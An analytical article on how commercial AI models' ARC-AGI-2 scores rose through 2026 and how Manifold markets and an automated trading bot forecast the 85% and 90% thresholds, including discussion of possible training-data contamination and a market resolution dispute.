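However, the Good Judgment forecasters had a large advantage because they made their final forecast when the contest closed in early November, when the best public score was known to be below 28%. The Manifold prices were probably from about two months earlier. By late October, Manifold's price for a score of 50% or more had fallen to 6%, close to the 4% that the Good Judgment forecasters gave to scores of 45% or more.

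## How commercial models reached 85% after the deadline, and the market on 90%

The contest's compute limit did not apply to commercial models, and their scores rose much faster than those of the contest entries. The best verified score went from about 3% in April 2025 to 54% in December, then reached 84.6% on 12 February 2026. That was 43 days after the Manifold markets' deadline. By November 2026 the record was 95.8%.

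### The scores in order

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 | OpenAI o3 (medium setting) | 3.0% | – |
| July 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | about 16% | – |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | about 10% | – |
| 18 November 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 45.1% | – |
| November 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
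| Early December 2025 | Poetiq's refinement system on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| 12 February 2026 | Google Gemini 3 Deep Think, updated | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | – |
| 2 September 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6 | 95.0% | – |
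| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

The o3 score is for a medium setting because the high-compute version timed out or gave no response on most tasks, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). Progress was slow and uneven for months after that, and GPT-5 scored lower than Grok 4 had a month earlier. Most of the year's rise came in the few weeks after 18 November. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) noted that day that Google's two new models had scored far higher than the refinement systems of Jeremy Berman and another developer, Pang. The figures from June 2026 onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

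Poetiq, an AI company, also announced a score of 75% in late December, using GPT-5.2. The score is not in the table because Poetiq ran its system on the public tasks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* treated the score as a sign of what the system might do on the official test.

Deep Think's 84.6% in February corresponds to 101.5 of the 120 tasks, and 85% would have needed 102. That gap of 0.4 points is much smaller than the variation expected from luck, which is about three points at this level. For practical purposes, a commercial model had reached the threshold six weeks into 2026, though it was not eligible for the grand prize.

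GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% in April at about a seventh of the cost, as *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding* reports. At $1.87 per task, it still cost about nine times what an entrant in the 2025 contest could spend.

### What pushed the scores up

One cause was longer reasoning. Models like Deep Think write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, so they can try an idea, check it and drop it. ARC Prize quotes a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 finds that its solution may break one of the puzzle's constraints and starts looking for another arrangement. On one public task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, while Deep Think used 138,000 to solve the same puzzle. Most of those were evidently unnecessary, but over the whole test the Deep Think preview scored 14 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro.

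Refinement systems add a similar loop from outside the model. Poetiq's software has the model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, fixes its errors and combines the results of several independent runs, as The Decoder explains. This works well on ARC because every puzzle comes with solved examples, so the software can reject a program that fails any of them without knowing the answer to the test grid. A program that passes may still be wrong, since more than one rule can fit a handful of examples.

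With this method, Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but the cost per task rose 38-fold. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly $60 per task. ARC Prize expected AI companies to eventually build such loops into their products. GPT-5.2 Pro matched Poetiq's score within a week at half the price, although it is unclear from the score alone whether OpenAI used a similar loop.

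The third likely cause is that the models had already seen many ARC puzzles. ARC Prize sends each puzzle to a model as a grid of digits, with a prompt that mentions neither ARC nor colours. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the colours ARC uses for those digits, and a model could not work them out from the digits alone. ARC Prize concluded that the model must have learned from a lot of ARC data. It believes that training on the public puzzles is inflating scores on both versions of the benchmark, though it could not tell whether companies were doing this on purpose or how many points it added.

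The colour codes are good evidence that Google's model had been exposed to ARC material, but weak evidence about how that affected its score. Knowing that 3 means green does not help solve a puzzle, and the model could have learned this from the public tasks or from papers about them, so it does not suggest that the hidden tasks had leaked. The worry is that the hidden tasks resemble the public ones closely enough for practice to help. NVARC had already shown with its synthetic puzzles how useful such practice can be.

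Training data cannot account for the whole rise, because Poetiq added 23 points to Gemini 3 Pro without retraining it. But ARC Prize also argues that refinement only works if the underlying model already has enough knowledge of the type of task. If so, some of those 23 points may have depended on familiarity with the puzzles too, and the effects of refinement and training data can't be cleanly separated.

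### Engineering and new ideas

ARC Prize wrote in its December 2025 results post that engineering was now the main obstacle to reaching 85%, while reaching it cheaply still required new scientific ideas. The first claim soon held up, as Deep Think scored 84.6% ten weeks later.

The second half is harder to judge. Four contest teams passed 85% on the private test in 2026, so they did solve the efficiency problem within a year. They may have done so largely by using better open models. Better methods probably helped too, since Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public ranking. NVARC had led the 2025 ranking with 27.64%, using a main model about fifty times that size.

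### Better reasoning, or practice at one kind of puzzle?

If the models had become better at reasoning about unfamiliar problems, they should also have improved on problems in a different format. ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation released in March 2026, can test this because it puts a system into small interactive games without explaining the rules or the goal.

The early results favoured the sceptics. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%, although the same model had just reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. However, the ARC-AGI-3 games also require exploration, planning and memory, which the grid puzzles hardly test, so a model could have become much better at inferring rules and still have failed. The scoring is also strict, because it depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a person.

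According to ARC Prize, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September. Scores this high depend partly on the set-up. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 scored 100% with an adapter that lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard conditions ARC Prize uses to compare companies, the reported score was 70.3%, still far above 0.43%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that the gains are real. Once the leading models had worked out how a game operates, they generally finished it in about as many actions as people need, far fewer than brute-force programs take. It is hard to see how practice on static coloured grids would produce that efficiency. But companies had a little over five months between the release of ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6's score, and could have trained on similar games, so the same doubt applies to these results.

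The sceptics' case is stronger for some models than for others. In ARC Prize's table, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on the newer ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores almost as high on ARC-AGI-2, at 81.7%, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The best laboratories' models do seem to have become better at reasoning, but a score of around 85% on ARC-AGI-2 is poor evidence of that, because a model can evidently reach it while doing poorly on ARC-AGI-3.

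### Betting on 90% by the end of March

The February result made a higher threshold look reachable. Traders on Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* bet on whether this would happen before April 2026. The market was small, with 63 traders and Ṁ5,700 traded in the latest surviving copy.

The most active commenter on the 90% market was Terminator2, an automated trader that explained its bets. With six weeks left, it put the chance of Yes below 5% and bought No. It wrote that the record was 54%, so a model would have to gain another 36 points. It repeated this argument in several comments as the price moved between about 45% and 60%. When the price reached 60%, the bot attributed the rise to "speculative money, not new information".

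The bot, Terminator2, had missed Deep Think's new score of 84.6%. It wrote that 43 days remained until the end of March, which dates its comments to 16 February, four days after that score. One user replied that its analysis was outdated. Another, snigus, called it a "stupid bot" and told it the new score. Terminator2 then raised its estimate to about 40% and sold some of its No shares.

A rapid rise in the price should have prompted the bot to check whether something had happened. It had instead treated the price as a mistake by other people and bet more against them. Its other evidence was not much better:

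- It cited ARC Prize's view that progress on efficiency needed new science. The market set no limit on cost, so the relevant part was ARC Prize's view on accuracy, which was that engineering would be enough.
- It pointed out that traders gave the grand prize only even odds of being claimed before January 2027. But that prize required an open-source program on a tiny budget, a much harder condition than the one in this market.
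- It called 90% superhuman because the average person scores 60%. Deep Think had already passed that average by almost 25 points.

### Are the last points the hardest?

After its correction, Terminator2 still held some No shares, mainly because it thought the remaining puzzles would be the hardest. It wrongly claimed that the Foundation had designed these in particular to resist pattern-matching. The Foundation designed the whole test that way, and at least two ordinary people solved each task. It is more plausible that the puzzles the best model fails are likely to be difficult for other models too.

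One way to check is to look at the share of the test that the best system got wrong. Between 11 December and 12 February, this fell from 45.8% to 15.4%, which means it halved about every 40 days. Getting from 15.4% to 10% at the same pace would take

40 × log₂(15.4 / 10) ≈ 25 days,

so a model would have reached 90% in early March. Traders who bought Yes at 55% or 60% were therefore not being foolish, although a trend based on two scores from different companies is a fragile thing to bet on.

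Progress did slow sharply. The error rate took another 147 days to fall to 7.5%, with GPT-5.6 in July, and 131 more to reach 4.2%, with GPT-6.2. The bot was right that progress slows near the top, but it had made the same argument when it took the record to be 54%, and the next 30 points took only two months. The argument is of limited use to a trader who doesn't know where the slowdown will begin.

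There may also be some puzzles that no model will solve, which would keep scores below 100%. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries in ARC Prize's table since June 2026 have scored exactly 98.5%, and none has scored higher. Faulty or ambiguous tasks are one possible explanation. ARC Prize's account of the 2025 contest reports that the two people who tested the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. On ARC-AGI-2, scores have not yet levelled off at a shared maximum, and 90% was low enough that such a limit would hardly have mattered.

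### What counted as a model

In late February a trader posted that Confluence Labs, a startup, had scored 97.9% on the public tasks and was waiting for an official run. Its system was Google's Gemini model with a scaffold, software that organises the model's work. The market's question referred only to "any AI model" and did not specify a set of tasks, so one could argue that 97.9% already met it.

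On 24 and 25 February, snigus ruled that a model could use a general-purpose scaffold, such as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, but not one built for ARC. The user eapache objected that the distinction was slightly incoherent, because Claude Code also splits work among several copies of a model. That is true, but snigus was distinguishing scaffolds by purpose, not structure. ARC Prize similarly lists refinement systems in a separate category.

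The ruling was reasonable but late. One trader who sold Yes shares at that point complained that the question had changed since the original bet. Snigus felt bad and offered to make up the loss. Snigus also claimed to have no stake in the market and not to have created it. Snigus marked some comments "[snigus, not agents]", which suggests that AI agents shared CalibratedGhosts, the account that posted the ruling.

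That label may have caused another error. Manifold adds automatic summaries of creators' comments to its market pages, and the one for 24 February includes the condition that a model must reach the score "without agents". Snigus's comment contains no such condition, and its example, Claude Code, is an agent. The condition probably came from misreading the signature as a rule.

The ruling does not explain most of the fall in the price, because the market had already dropped from 57% in an early copy (Manifold) to 20% in another that predates the ruling (Manifold). It was back up to 29% in early March, when Terminator2 bought No again, and later copies show 32% (Manifold) and 18% (Manifold). The first drop more likely happened because excitement over Deep Think wore off and no model followed it past 90%.

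For its March bet, the bot estimated a 12% chance because the best single models scored between 30% and 50%, even though it had acknowledged Deep Think's 84.6% about two weeks earlier. It also traded badly, paying about Ṁ0.71 each for No shares after selling some when they were worth about Ṁ0.45.

No model had a verified score above 90% by the end of March. Deep Think still held the record when GPT-5.5 came out in April, and GPT-5.6 became the first to pass 90% on 9 July, 100 days after the deadline. The market should therefore have resolved No, though the last surviving copy shows it still open. For a No outcome, the bot's estimate of 5%, based on an outdated record, has a Brier score of 0.0025. Its later estimate of 40%, based on the correct record, has a much worse score of 0.16.
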